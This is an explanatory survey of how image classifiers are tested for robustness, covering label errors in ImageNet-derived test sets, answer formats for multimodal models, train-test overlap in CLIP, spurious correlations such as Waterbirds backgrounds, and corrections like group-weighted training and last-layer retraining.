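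Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people label about 90% of the 7,500 images correctly. DenseNet-121, which they had not used in the filtering, classified only about 2% correctly, although ordinary classifiers get at least 90% on the usual images of these classes. The errors therefore extend well beyond ResNet-50, and different networks must share weaknesses.

But an accuracy of 2% doesn't show how often such images occur. In the dragonfly example, the filter removed 89% of the candidates. The method can also distort the ranking of classifiers. Suppose two classifiers each fail on 200 of 1,000 images, and 100 of these failures are the same. On a test set made from classifier A's errors, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. On a test set made from B's errors, the scores are reversed, even though the two are equally accurate on the original images. Any classifier that resembles ResNet-50 has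 a similar disadvantage on ImageNet-A.

Filtering by errors also concentrates wrong labels. If 20 of 1,000 candidates have a wrong label and a classifier is right on 90% of the rest, its predictions will differ from the labels on 98 correctly labeled images and probably on all 20 mislabeled ones. Wrong labels then make up 17% of the filtered set, compared with 2% of the candidates. This is why the manual review is essential, and any wrong labels the reviewers miss will count against good classifiers.

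ImageNet-R consists of 30,000 renditions of ImageNet objects, such as paintings, cartoons and toys. ImageNet's annotators were told to avoid drawings and paintings, so ImageNet-R contains the kind of image that ImageNet left out. Renditions often have simplified textures, but they may also exaggerate an object's shape, leave out the background or show a typical pose, and any of these differences could cause a drop in accuracy. ImageNet-R also includes some natural images, at least 5% of the set by the estimate of Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*), who hand-labeled 1,000 images from each of 12 test sets and trained a program to separate natural images from renditions.

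### Wrong and missing labels

All these test sets use ImageNet's list of classes, and ImageNet's original labels have serious problems. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled the whole validation set and called the result ReImageNet. They trained seven annotators, gave them related classes in groups and had them study the images of each class before labeling any. The annotators drew a box around every object that stood out at first sight and gave it all the class names that applied, helped by suggestions from several models.

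About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes. In 33.3% of images, more than one label is valid, for example because a desk holds both a mouse and a keyboard or a cardigan is made of wool. Earlier audits found this in 11% to 22% of images. The difference partly reflects how carefully annotators look. The team first labeled every visible object, but stopped because the results depended on how far each person zoomed in. The annotators were not experts on most animal species, the models' suggestions may have influenced them, and a second round of checks was still under way when the paper appeared. The 12% figure is therefore an estimate, though it is based on much better information than the original labels were.

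Wrong labels can make a classifier look less robust than it is. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of both the standard and the shifted images and never agrees with a wrong label. If 5% of the standard labels and 12% of the shifted labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 76% on the standard images and 70.4% on the shifted ones. The apparent drop of 5.6 points comes entirely from the wrong labels.

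To see whether this happens in practice, Volkov and colleagues estimated the label errors in six test sets derived from ImageNet without relabeling them. They kept only the images on which two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's SigLIP 2, gave the same answer, having chosen these models because their errors on ImageNet had little in common. They counted how often the shared answer differed from the label. For ImageNet they used the corrected labels, so a disagreement should mean that both models were wrong. The derived sets kept their published labels, so a disagreement there could also mean that the label was wrong.

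| Test set | Disagreement with its own labels | Disagreement with corrected ImageNet labels, same classes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 14.8% | 2.6% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 13.4% | 4.7% | 2.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 11.2% | 4.7% | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 9.0% | 5.3% | 1.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.0% | 3.0% | 1.7 |

Volkov and colleagues interpret the ratios to mean that the estimated error rates are 1.7 to 5.8 times ImageNet's. They also treat the excess disagreement as a minimum number of mislabeled images. For ImageNetV2, the models agreed on 6,801 images, so the minimum is (11.15% − 4.74%) × 6,801, or 436 images.

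The calculation assumes that the two models are wrong together equally often on ImageNet and on the derived sets. This is plausible for ImageNetV2, which resembles ImageNet. It is much less plausible for ImageNet-A, which consists of images that mislead classifiers, and the highest ratio comes from that set. The comparison is also uneven, because an answer counts as correct on ImageNet if it matches any of several valid labels, while a derived set usually accepts only one. If an image labeled "mouse" also shows a desk, and both models answer "desk", this counts as a label error even though the label is only incomplete. The ratios are good evidence that the derived sets need an audit, but weaker evidence of how many labels are false.

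### Answer formats for multimodal language models

Label quality affects some models much more than others. With the corrected labels, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while the accuracy of EVA-02, a strong classifier trained on ImageNet, stayed at about 91%. A likely reason is that EVA-02 learned from ImageNet's training images what each label means in practice. For instance, the class "ear" is defined as spikes of grain, but most of its images show corn. A multimodal language model such as GPT-5.4, which accepts images and answers in free text, has to rely on the ordinary meaning of the name.

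The tester also has to turn the free text into one of the 1,000 labels. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) compared the usual methods on an earlier relabeling of 625 classes. With open answers, the model names the object in its own words, and a text encoder (a program that represents meanings as lists of numbers) finds the closest class name. With a closed list, the prompt contains all 1,000 names and the model must choose one. Models sometimes answer with a name not on the list, which the tester can count as an error or match to the closest listed name.

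| Model | Open answer | Closed list, other names count as errors | Closed list, other names matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 81.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 76.7% | 71.4% | 74.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 70.6% | 52.8% | 62.8% |
| InternVL3.5 | 68.2% | 72.4% | 72.6% |

On the same images with the same corrected labels, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy is 2.4 points higher than InternVL3.5's with open answers but almost 10 points lower with a closed list and matching. Changing only how names outside the list are treated shifts LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy by 10 points.

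Many evaluations use multiple choice instead, often with four options. This makes the task easier, since a guess is right a quarter of the time and the wrong options may be obviously wrong. When Kisel and colleagues replaced random wrong options with classes that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one, accuracy fell by 10 to 15%. The number of images per request and their order also affected the results.

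Correcting the labels nearly halved the gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02, from 13.7 points to 7.7, when GPT-4o was given the format that suited it best. Scoring rules also affect such figures. Kisel and colleagues counted any answer as correct if an image had no valid label, which was true of 4.3% of their images, while Volkov and colleagues excluded such images. Because the scoring and the tests differed, GPT-4o's 82.4% in one paper and GPT-5.4's 77.6% in the other do not show that the older model is better. The first figure comes from answers chosen from a closed list, on 625 classes that leave out most of the difficult animals, and the second from open answers on all 1,000 classes.

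A robustness test is safest when it uses the same format and scoring rules for the standard and shifted images. Even then, the format can affect scores differently on the shifted images. For example, a model asked an open question might describe a painted dog as "a watercolor", which is a reasonable answer but matches the wrong class or none.

### Independence after web-scale training

ImageNet contains few drawings, so a test set of drawings is clearly new to a classifier trained only on ImageNet. This is much less certain for CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, because it was trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, and test images often come from the internet too. OpenAI did not publish CLIP's training data, so researchers study versions of the model trained on LAION-400M, a public dataset of similar size.

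Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched LAION-400M for near-duplicates of test images. They found near-duplicates of 1,553 of the 50,889 drawings in ImageNet-Sketch (3.1%) and of 297 of the 30,000 images in ImageNet-R. They found none for ObjectNet, which consists of photographs taken for that dataset. ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of 2.7% of its validation images, so the standard test is not fully independent of the training data either.

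Near-duplicates can explain at most 3.1 points of CLIP's accuracy, because only 3.1% of the test images have one in the training data. Training images that are merely similar to the test images might matter more. CLIP was right on 69% of the drawings with a duplicate in the training data but on only 35% of those without a close match. Similar training images may not have caused this difference, though, because typical drawings are probably both easier to recognize and more common on the internet.

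For each test image, the researchers found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then removed every image that was even more similar from a reduced version of LAION-400M, so that the remaining web data were no closer to the test set than ImageNet was. For ImageNet-Sketch, this meant removing 8.3 million of about 200 million images. A new CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch's drawings, compared with 50.2% before the removal. A classifier trained on ImageNet with the same standard accuracy would be expected to score about 14%. They concluded that highly similar images were not the main reason for CLIP's success.

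However, removing the drawings most similar to the test images leaves many other drawings, from which a model could still learn how drawings in general look. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) found that at least 6.4% of the images in a training set reduced in this way were still renditions. To remove the whole style, they used the program that separates natural images from renditions, set so strictly that 98% of the images it accepted in a validation sample were natural. This gave 57 million natural images. They trained one CLIP model on these and another on 57 million random images from the same source, and cleaned the test sets in the same way.

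The model trained only on natural images scored 39.7% on natural test images and 17.8% on renditions. The other model scored 37.0% and 39.6%. Replacing 13 million of the natural training images with renditions raised accuracy on renditions to 40.8% and hardly changed accuracy on natural images. Most of the other model's advantage on renditions therefore came from training on renditions, even if none of them resembled a particular test image.

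The two studies are compatible, because they removed different things. Together they suggest that searching for duplicates is a weak test of whether test data is independent of the training data. The models in the later experiment had low accuracy and were trained on far less data than the largest systems, but the relative loss of accuracy on renditions was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million. The experiment also concerns only one kind of shift. Leaving renditions out of the training data did no comparable harm on natural photographs such as those in ObjectNet.

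Whether overlap between training and test data matters depends on the purpose of the test. ImageNet-R is a reasonable test for someone who needs a program to label drawings, since a model trained on many drawings is useful for that task. But it cannot show how well the same model would classify images in a style absent from its training data. Testing that requires knowing what the training data contained, which the developers of many commercial models keep secret. Testers can avoid this problem by creating changes that are unlikely to exist on the internet, as LAION-C does with artificial distortions.

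### Checks for a new test set

Before testing any classifier, the tester should mix the old and new images and put them through the same annotation process. Engstrom and colleagues showed workers grids of ten original images, ten from ImageNetV2, 22 other candidates and six control images that did not show the class. They flagged a grid if the worker selected more than one control image or fewer than six images in total, and discarded the work of people with many flagged grids. If workers select the old images clearly more often than the new ones, the new set is harder to recognize, and the tester should say so when reporting a drop in accuracy.

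Testers should not use the same annotations to choose the images in a test set and to describe that set. With 20 annotators per image, a tester can use 10 to choose the images and the other 10 to measure the selection frequency. This is the same precaution as finding the weakest group on one half of the data and measuring it on the other.

If a model helped choose the images, the tester should set aside a random sample of the candidates before filtering and report accuracy on it too. The ranking should either flag the filtering model and others from the same family or leave them out.

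To check the labels, two people can independently list every valid class for each image in a random sample, without seeing the published label. With 400 images and an error rate of 12%, the 95% margin of error is about 3.2 percentage points either way. The sample should include images that classifiers get right, because checking only their errors finds the wrong labels that lower a score but misses those that raise it. The standard test set needs the same audit, since the measured drop in accuracy depends on the labels in both sets. People should also try to classify the new images, to show how many are recognizable.

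If the training data are public, the tester can search them for the nearest neighbors of each test image and estimate how common its style or condition is in the data overall. The tester can also take new photographs after the model's release and keep them offline, which is useful when the training data are secret. The training data then can't contain copies of these photographs, though they may contain similar styles. Newer photographs also differ from older ones because phones, cars and packaging change. To account for this, the tester can photograph some ordinary scenes at the same time with the same cameras, and compare the model's results on the shifted images with its results on these scenes instead of on the old test set.

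## Testing for spurious correlations

A standard test set doesn't reveal a spurious correlation, even if its labels are perfect, because it contains the same correlation as the training data. Testing for the correlation is straightforward if someone suspects the right feature, but much less reliable if nobody does.

### Why average error rewards the wrong feature

Much of the research uses Waterbirds, a dataset with a deliberate spurious correlation. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or forest. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, which gave four groups of very different sizes.

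| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy of a rule that reads only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |

The counts add up to 4,795, and Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, list them for the same groups. (*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* has the same four numbers but attaches them to the wrong groups.)

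A rule that uses only the background is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 training images, or 95.0%. Suppose another rule uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time on any background. It would work far better in new places, but it makes about 480 errors on the training set, compared with 240 for the background rule. Training that minimizes average error therefore favors the background rule.

A network can also use both the bird and the background, in which case the group sizes determine how much weight the background gets. On land, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3,498 to 56, or about 62 to 1. To minimize its average error, a classifier should call a bird on land a waterbird only if the bird's appearance is more than 62 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird. On water, waterbirds outnumber landbirds by only 5.7 to 1, so weaker evidence is enough to identify a landbird there.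 Using the background this way reduces average error as long as the mix of images stays the same.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network on these images in the usual way. It classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3% when they weighted the groups as in the training set, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. The network had memorized the exceptions without learning much from them. The average stays high because misclassifying 40% of a group with 1.2% of the weight lowers it by only half a percentage point.

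The same pattern appeared in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, where the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so gender is a useful cue. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but accuracy on the worst group was 41.1%.

### Testing a suspected attribute

The tester starts by listing attributes that could accompany the label without defining it, such as the place, the season, the camera, a watermark or another object in the scene. People who know how the images were made, such as radiographers for X-rays, can often name the most likely ones. Someone then records each attribute for every test image, preferably without seeing the classifier's predictions.

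Each combination of a label and attribute values is a group. With |Y| labels and attributes that take |A₁|, |A₂| and so on up to |A_M| values, the number of groups is

K = |Y| · |A₁| · |A₂| · … · |A_M|.

With two labels, one yes-or-no attribute gives four groups and five give 64. Testing many suspected attributes therefore requires either a very large test set or several separate tests, and separate tests can miss a failure that occurs only when two attributes appear together.

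The next step is to get enough test images for every group. A random sample of 1,000 images from the Waterbirds training mix would contain about 12 waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem in their validation and test sets by putting half of each kind of bird on each background. Testers who work with real photographs have to search for the rare combinations or take new pictures, and sometimes few examples exist. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) had 20,260 CelebA test images, but only 165 showed blond men. At 40% accuracy, the 95% margin of error for that group is about 7.5 percentage points either way.

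The report should give the number of images and the accuracy for each group, the lowest group accuracy, and the average accuracy with the weights used to compute it. Comparisons between groups with the same label are the most informative. If a classifier correctly identifies 95% of waterbirds on water but 60% of waterbirds on land, the background is the most likely cause. A difference in accuracy between waterbirds and landbirds might only mean that one kind is harder to recognize, or that the classifier predicts one label too often.

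Groups with the same label can differ in more than the spurious feature. Blond men may have shorter hair than blond women, for example, so less of it is visible. A useful control is to train the same network on data without the spurious correlation. *Last Layer Re-Training* did this with versions of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when the training backgrounds were uncorrelated with the birds, 73.8% when 95% of them matched, and 38.4% when all of them matched. Since the test images were the same, the correlation must have caused most of the drop.

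### Several cues at once in 194 models

Vision-language models can classify images without training on the task, by comparing each image with short descriptions and choosing the closest. Web images contain many correlations like the one between birds and backgrounds, even though the models' developers didn't put them there deliberately. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models from 16 families, with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Together, the models covered 24 training datasets.

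The researchers used CelebA to test with one spurious attribute and UrbanCars to test with two. UrbanCars consists of composite images, and the task is to tell city cars, such as sedans and sports cars, from country cars, such as jeeps and pickups. Each image has a city or countryside background and a second object associated with one of those settings, such as a traffic light or a cow. The combinations of car, background and object form eight groups, and the most difficult are those where both the background and the object don't match the car.

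They then calculated Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no consistent relation.

| Correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

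Larger models tended to do better on ImageNet and on the worst CelebA group, but size hardly predicted accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor. Three models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.0%, 85.0% and 83.1% correctly classified 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% of the worst UrbanCars group, so the first and third differed by 55 points there despite nearly equal ImageNet accuracy.

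Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so a model that scores 31.2% is making systematic errors. The car's surroundings may be misleading it, but a general tendency to answer "country car" would also produce a low score. Results by type of group help separate these explanations. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 where both cues matched the car and 0.16 where both contradicted it. The correlations between the amount of training data and accuracy were 0.53 and 0.54, respectively. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models make better use of context, which helps only when the context matches the car.

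Larger models often have newer training data, so the researchers also compared models that differed only in size. Using a larger model raised ImageNet accuracy in 25 of 26 comparisons, by 2.6 points on average. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, with an average change of −4.2 points. This is weak evidence that increasing size lowers worst-group accuracy, because the 26 comparisons reuse many of the same models and a single fall from 76.8% to 31.2% accounts for 1.8 of the 4.2 points. The results are better evidence that the effect of size is unpredictable. In one series of four models, worst-group accuracy went from 72.8% to 48.8%, then 70.0%, then 78.4% as size increased.

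Sarridis and colleagues found more benefit in curated training data, which developers filter for quality. Models trained on the curated dataset DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, while models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered dataset of similar size, averaged 54.1%. They attribute this gap of about 25 points to curation alone, but the comparison doesn't justify that conclusion because the two averages cover different kinds of models. Their results include a closer comparison between DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B, because DataComp-1B was filtered from the same source. Models trained on DataComp-1B did much better on ImageNet (77.3% against 54.0%) and on the worst CelebA group (81.1% against 52.7%), but both sets of models averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars. Curation can evidently help, but the benefit depends on what the filter selects and which cue the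 test contains.

Replacing the descriptions with a set of 80 standard phrases raised the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy from 0.05 to 0.19, which is still weak. The decline from ImageNet to CelebA to UrbanCars remained. Only six of the 194 models ranked in the top 20 on both CelebA and UrbanCars, so a good result for one spurious attribute is limited evidence about another.

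### Attributes that nobody suspected

All these tests need someone to name the attribute first. When no one can, testers often begin with heat maps, which mark the pixels that contributed most to an answer. A common method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the network's score for a class and shares it out backwards, layer by layer. If z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the next layer, and R_j is the share of neuron j, then neuron i receives

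R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j.

Attribution shares calculated for each pixel form a heat map. Delzer and Bender added a watermark to a corner of CelebA photographs and made it bolder in most pictures of smiling people. A classifier trained to detect smiles learned to use the watermark, and the heat maps clearly highlighted the corner as well as the mouth.

Heat maps work less well when a cue covers the whole image, such as a color cast, or lies in the same place as the object. If a heat map highlights part of a face, the classifier could have used a smile, a beard or make-up. A person can also look at dozens of maps without seeing an image in which the cue mattered.

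Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) is meant to solve the last problem by clustering. It computes a heat map for every image of a class and groups the heat maps by pairwise similarity. A person then examines each cluster and decides whether it reflects a sensible way of recognizing the class. Delzer and Bender tested this method on small datasets, most of which had 1,000 images and only ten in each rare group. They chose these sizes to imitate medicine and other fields where data are scarce.

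SpRAy worked almost perfectly on simple artificial images in which the cue was the brightness of the background. On the faces with watermarks, it assigned 30 images to a group that should have had ten, and only six of the 30 belonged there. When the task was hair color and the cue was gender, it produced no usable groups, and the clusters often followed the background color instead. In microscope images of tissue from two hospitals, SpRAy did not detect the hospitals' different color casts and instead picked out a few images with a black bar across them.

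These clusters may reflect real correlations in the data. In so small a sample, background color may have matched hair color by chance, and the black bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue. But a cluster shows only that some heat maps look alike. To find out whether the feature causes errors, the tester still has to label it and measure accuracy in each group. Delzer and Bender had a large advantage over most testers because they knew which cue to look for. Automatic clustering programs almost never separated the groups correctly, so Delzer and Bender drew the boundaries by hand after trying many settings.

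Another approach starts from the classifier's errors, on the theory that a network learns the easy cue first and fails on the images that contradict it. Suppose that a share ρ of the images follow the link and that the classifier's answer matches the cue with probability 1 − ε. Garg and colleagues show that, with two classes, the share of errors that break the link is

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

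When ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, images whose cue conflicts with their label account for 72% of the errors, although they make up only 5% of the data. When ε = 0.10, they account for 32%, and most of the errors are unrelated to the cue.

Garg and colleagues built a classifier that sends the images it gets wrong to a separate "hard" branch of each class and trains on them again. On Waterbirds, the hard branches captured 82% of landbirds on water and 74% of waterbirds on land. On CelebA, the hard branch for blond hair captured 73% of blond men, but up to 26% of blond women may have gone there too. At the training set's proportions, the branch would then hold about 1,000 men and as many as 5,900 women, so someone browsing it could easily miss what the men have in common. The method did better at improving the classifier, with worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA.

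Searching a classifier's errors for spurious correlations has two further weaknesses. A network that memorizes its training set leaves no training errors to examine, so the tester must stop training early or use new images. And if the data contain no exceptions to a correlation, no error can expose it. In that case, the tester can alter an image until the classifier's answer changes, then check which alterations were needed. If making the watermark bolder changes the answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" while the mouth stays the same, the classifier is clearly using the watermark as a cue. This method requires a program that makes realistic edits and a person to judge them.

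### Hospitals and cameras

Some cues are hard to find because people don't notice them or don't think of them as part of the picture. In the best-known case, Zech and colleagues studied classifiers that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays (2018). Delzer and Bender recount that a classifier relied on markers that differed between hospitals, and the hospitals had different rates of pneumonia. *Last Layer Re-Training* describes the markers as metal tokens in the scans.

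A classifier can appear to detect pneumonia when it only recognizes the hospital marker on an X-ray. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 X-rays from hospital A show pneumonia, compared with 50 of 1,000 from hospital B. A program that recognizes only the hospital gives every image from A the same score, which is higher than the score it gives every image from B. Given a random patient with pneumonia and a random patient without it, the program ranks the sick patient higher 75% of the time if it breaks ties by chance. Within either hospital, it does no better than guessing. The tester should report results for each hospital separately, and for a hospital that contributed no training images.

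Delzer and Bender observed the effect in a classifier of tissue images. In one version of the data, 98% of the healthy samples came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous samples came from another. The classifier's accuracy was 99.0% on validation images with the same mix, but 55.3% on a test set with groups of equal size and 9.2% on the worst group in that set.

Cameras and image processing leave traces that are even less visible. In 2025, Ramos and colleagues reported that many image encoders, the networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, preserve information about the camera and the file's compression. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) suspected that this happens because people photograph or process different subjects differently. Among the about 40 million images in a web dataset that still had camera data, for example, those with captions about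 football tended to have longer focal lengths than those of plots of land.

To test this explanation, they recompressed ImageNet's training images with 22 JPEG settings and randomly assigned one setting to each class. In each version of the dataset, a chosen percentage of images received their class's setting and the rest received a random one. With no link between setting and class, the trained network's features predicted the compression setting hardly better than chance. As the link grew stronger, the features predicted the setting more accurately. They also became better at predicting resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not linked to the classes. Strong links lowered accuracy on the original test images but raised it on test images with the same link. A standard test set, drawn from the same source as the training images, would therefore have shown accuracy rising as the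 classifier became less reliable.

Stojnić and colleagues also used a test that works on trained encoders. They labeled each test image twice by finding the most similar training images. In the first run, training images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image, and all others had a different one. In the second run, training images of the correct class had a different compression, and all others had the same one as the test image. The two accuracies would be equal if compression did not affect the encoder, so the gap between them measures how much compression interferes.

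Random blurring, color changes and conversion to gray during training reduced the traces considerably. They also raised accuracy on the drawings of ImageNet-Sketch from 26.4% to 30.0%. Part of that gain may come from the network depending less on color, which should help it with black-and-white drawings regardless of the traces.

### Group-weighted training

Once the tester knows the groups, developers can use them to correct the classifier. Group-weighted training, which Sagawa and colleagues call group DRO, replaces the average error with the error of the worst group. If L_g is the average loss on group g, the aim is to make the largest L_g as small as possible. The procedure has four steps:

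1. Give every group the same weight, q_g.
2. Measure the loss on some images from each group.
3. Multiply each weight by exp(η · L_g), where η sets the speed of the change, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the weighted loss, then return to step 2.

For example, suppose the four Waterbirds groups start with weights of 25%, and their losses are 0.1 for landbirds on land, 0.5 for landbirds on water, 1.5 for waterbirds on land and 0.2 for waterbirds on water. With η = 1, the weight of waterbirds on land rises to 53% in one step. The 56 images in this group, the smallest of the four, then influence the network more than the other 4,739 together, until their loss falls.

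Reweighting the groups may achieve little on its own, because a large network can memorize every training image, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups and leaves no differences to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore made memorizing harder with a strong penalty on large parameters. They also added a term C/√n_g to the loss of each group, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant, because accuracy drops most between training images and new images in small groups.

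| Training method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.0% | 97.3% | 41.1% | 94.8% |
| Group-weighted | 76.9% | 97.4% | 41.1% | 94.7% |
| Group-weighted, strong penalty | 84.6% | 96.6% | 86.7% | 93.5% |
| Same, with the term for group size | 90.5% | 93.7% | 87.8% | 93.4% |

The penalty alone does not remove the reliance on the background. Ordinary training with the same penalty had a worst-group accuracy of only 21.3% on Waterbirds, because the network could no longer memorize the exceptions and got many of them wrong. The fall in average accuracy is expected, since the averages weight the groups as in the training data, where the background helps predict the label.

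A simpler method is to sample equally often from each group throughout training. After tuning, it came close to group-weighted training on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% compared with 91.4%.

### Last-layer retraining

*Last Layer Re-Training* proposes a correction that takes less computation because it retrains only the network's last layer, which combines the learned features into an answer. In the experiment behind this proposal, a network trained on ordinary Waterbirds images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when the researchers replaced the test backgrounds with plain gray. For a network that had never seen a bird on an atypical background in training, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks had learned to recognize the birds, but their last layers gave the background too much weight.

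The developer first trains the network as usual, then discards the last layer and keeps everything else fixed. The next step is to make a small balanced dataset by taking every image in the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others. A new last layer learns from these images alone, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. The researchers repeated this with ten random selections and averaged the results. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. (The starting points differ from those of Sagawa and colleagues because the training settings differ.)

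The method can recover only what the network has learned. In another experiment, each image had a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half, and the task was to recognize the vehicle. When the digit always matched the vehicle in training, the new last layer could not correct for the network's reliance on the digit. When the digit did not match the vehicle in 1% of the training images, the network with the new last layer came close to the best possible accuracy.

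### The need for group labels

Group-weighted training requires knowing which group every training image belongs to, while last-layer retraining requires this only for the small balanced set. The group labels don't have to be perfect. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label in CelebA with a lipstick label and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Group-weighted training over the resulting 64 groups still reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct attribute and 37.8% for ordinary training.

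The number of images in the rare groups matters more. Delzer and Bender found that last-layer retraining often did almost nothing when each rare group had only eight training images. On one version of the hair-color task, worst-group accuracy fell from 38.2% to 35.8%. The network had memorized the images used for retraining, so it made almost no errors on them to learn from. *Last Layer Re-Training* recommends using images the network hasn't trained on for this reason, but Delzer and Bender had none to spare. On a medical dataset with 93 images per group, the same method raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%.

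Training with group labels from SpRAy lowered worst-group accuracy in some cases. On one version of the tissue images, group-weighted training raised it from 42.1% to 75.6% with the true groups but lowered it to 38.6% with SpRAy's. In a few other cases, the estimated groups gave better results than the true ones, probably by chance. The validation sets had only two images in each rare group, so measured accuracy in such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the researchers had to use these coarse figures to choose between versions of a classifier.

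The most successful method in their comparison needs no group labels. It edits images until the classifier's prediction changes, asks an expert whether the correct label has changed too, and adds the images the classifier got wrong to the training set. It had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of nine tests. However, the expert in these tests was a second network trained on balanced data, and real experts may be less consistent. Bender also helped to develop the method, so results from an independent team would be useful.

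Correcting for one cue can also affect others. Stojnić and colleagues mention earlier work in which reducing one bias amplified others. In their own experiments, however, correcting for JPEG compression also reduced sensitivity to resizing and to the camera. After any correction, the tester should therefore repeat the test for every attribute on the list, with images that were not used for the correction.

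## Testing changes of background

Testers can measure how much a classifier relies on the background by editing existing images or by collecting photographs of objects in unusual places. Edited images isolate the background's effect better, but photographs are closer to the conditions of use.

### The ImageNet-9 tests

The best-known set of edited images is ImageNet-9, which Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) describe in *Noise or Signal*. They grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, and kept 450 test images of each. The procedure has five steps:

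1. Cut out the object. ImageNet supplies a box around it, and a program traces the outline inside the box. A person then removes test images with bad outlines.
2. Show the object alone on black.
3. Paste it onto a background from another image of its own class.
4. Paste it onto a background from a randomly chosen class.
5. Show the background alone, with strips of the surroundings covering the object.

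For the last three steps, Xiao and colleagues avoided programs that fill a gap with plausible content. Such a program might put an insect into a gap on a flower.

They trained a ResNet-50 network on several versions of the data. The larger training set in the table has about four times as many images as the smaller one.

| Test images | Ordinary training, larger set | Ordinary training, smaller set | Training on random backgrounds |
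|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 86.0% | 73.2% |
| Object on black | 84.1% | 63.2% | 74.9% |
| Background from the same class | 89.9% | 73.8% | 71.3% |
| Background from a random class | 75.6% | 53.6% | 71.5% |
| Background alone | 43.6% | 40.5% | 14.6% |

The background gap is the accuracy with same-class backgrounds minus the accuracy with random-class backgrounds. For the network trained on the larger set, it is 14.3 percentage points. The gap slightly understates the effect of a wrong background, because the random class is the object's own one time in nine. If the network's accuracy is 89.9% in those cases, it must be about 73.8% in the others to average 75.6%, so the gap for wrong backgrounds alone is 16.1 points. Across ten models, the background gap was 6 to 14 points for those trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on only the nine classes.

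A small gap doesn't guarantee high accuracy on unfamiliar backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet had a gap of only 6.0 points, but its accuracy with random-class backgrounds was 76.3%, almost the same as the 75.6% in the table. Its gap was smaller because it did worse with same-class backgrounds (82.3%). The report should therefore include both accuracies.

Accuracy on backgrounds alone was 43.6%, compared with 11% for guessing among nine classes, so the backgrounds contain a lot of information about the label. Some of it may come from the object's size, which the covered area can reveal. A network trained only on objects against black got about 23% of the background images right. The shape of the covered area also matters. The network trained on the larger set was right on 55.8% of images in which a black silhouette replaced the object, but on 34.0% of those with a black rectangle.

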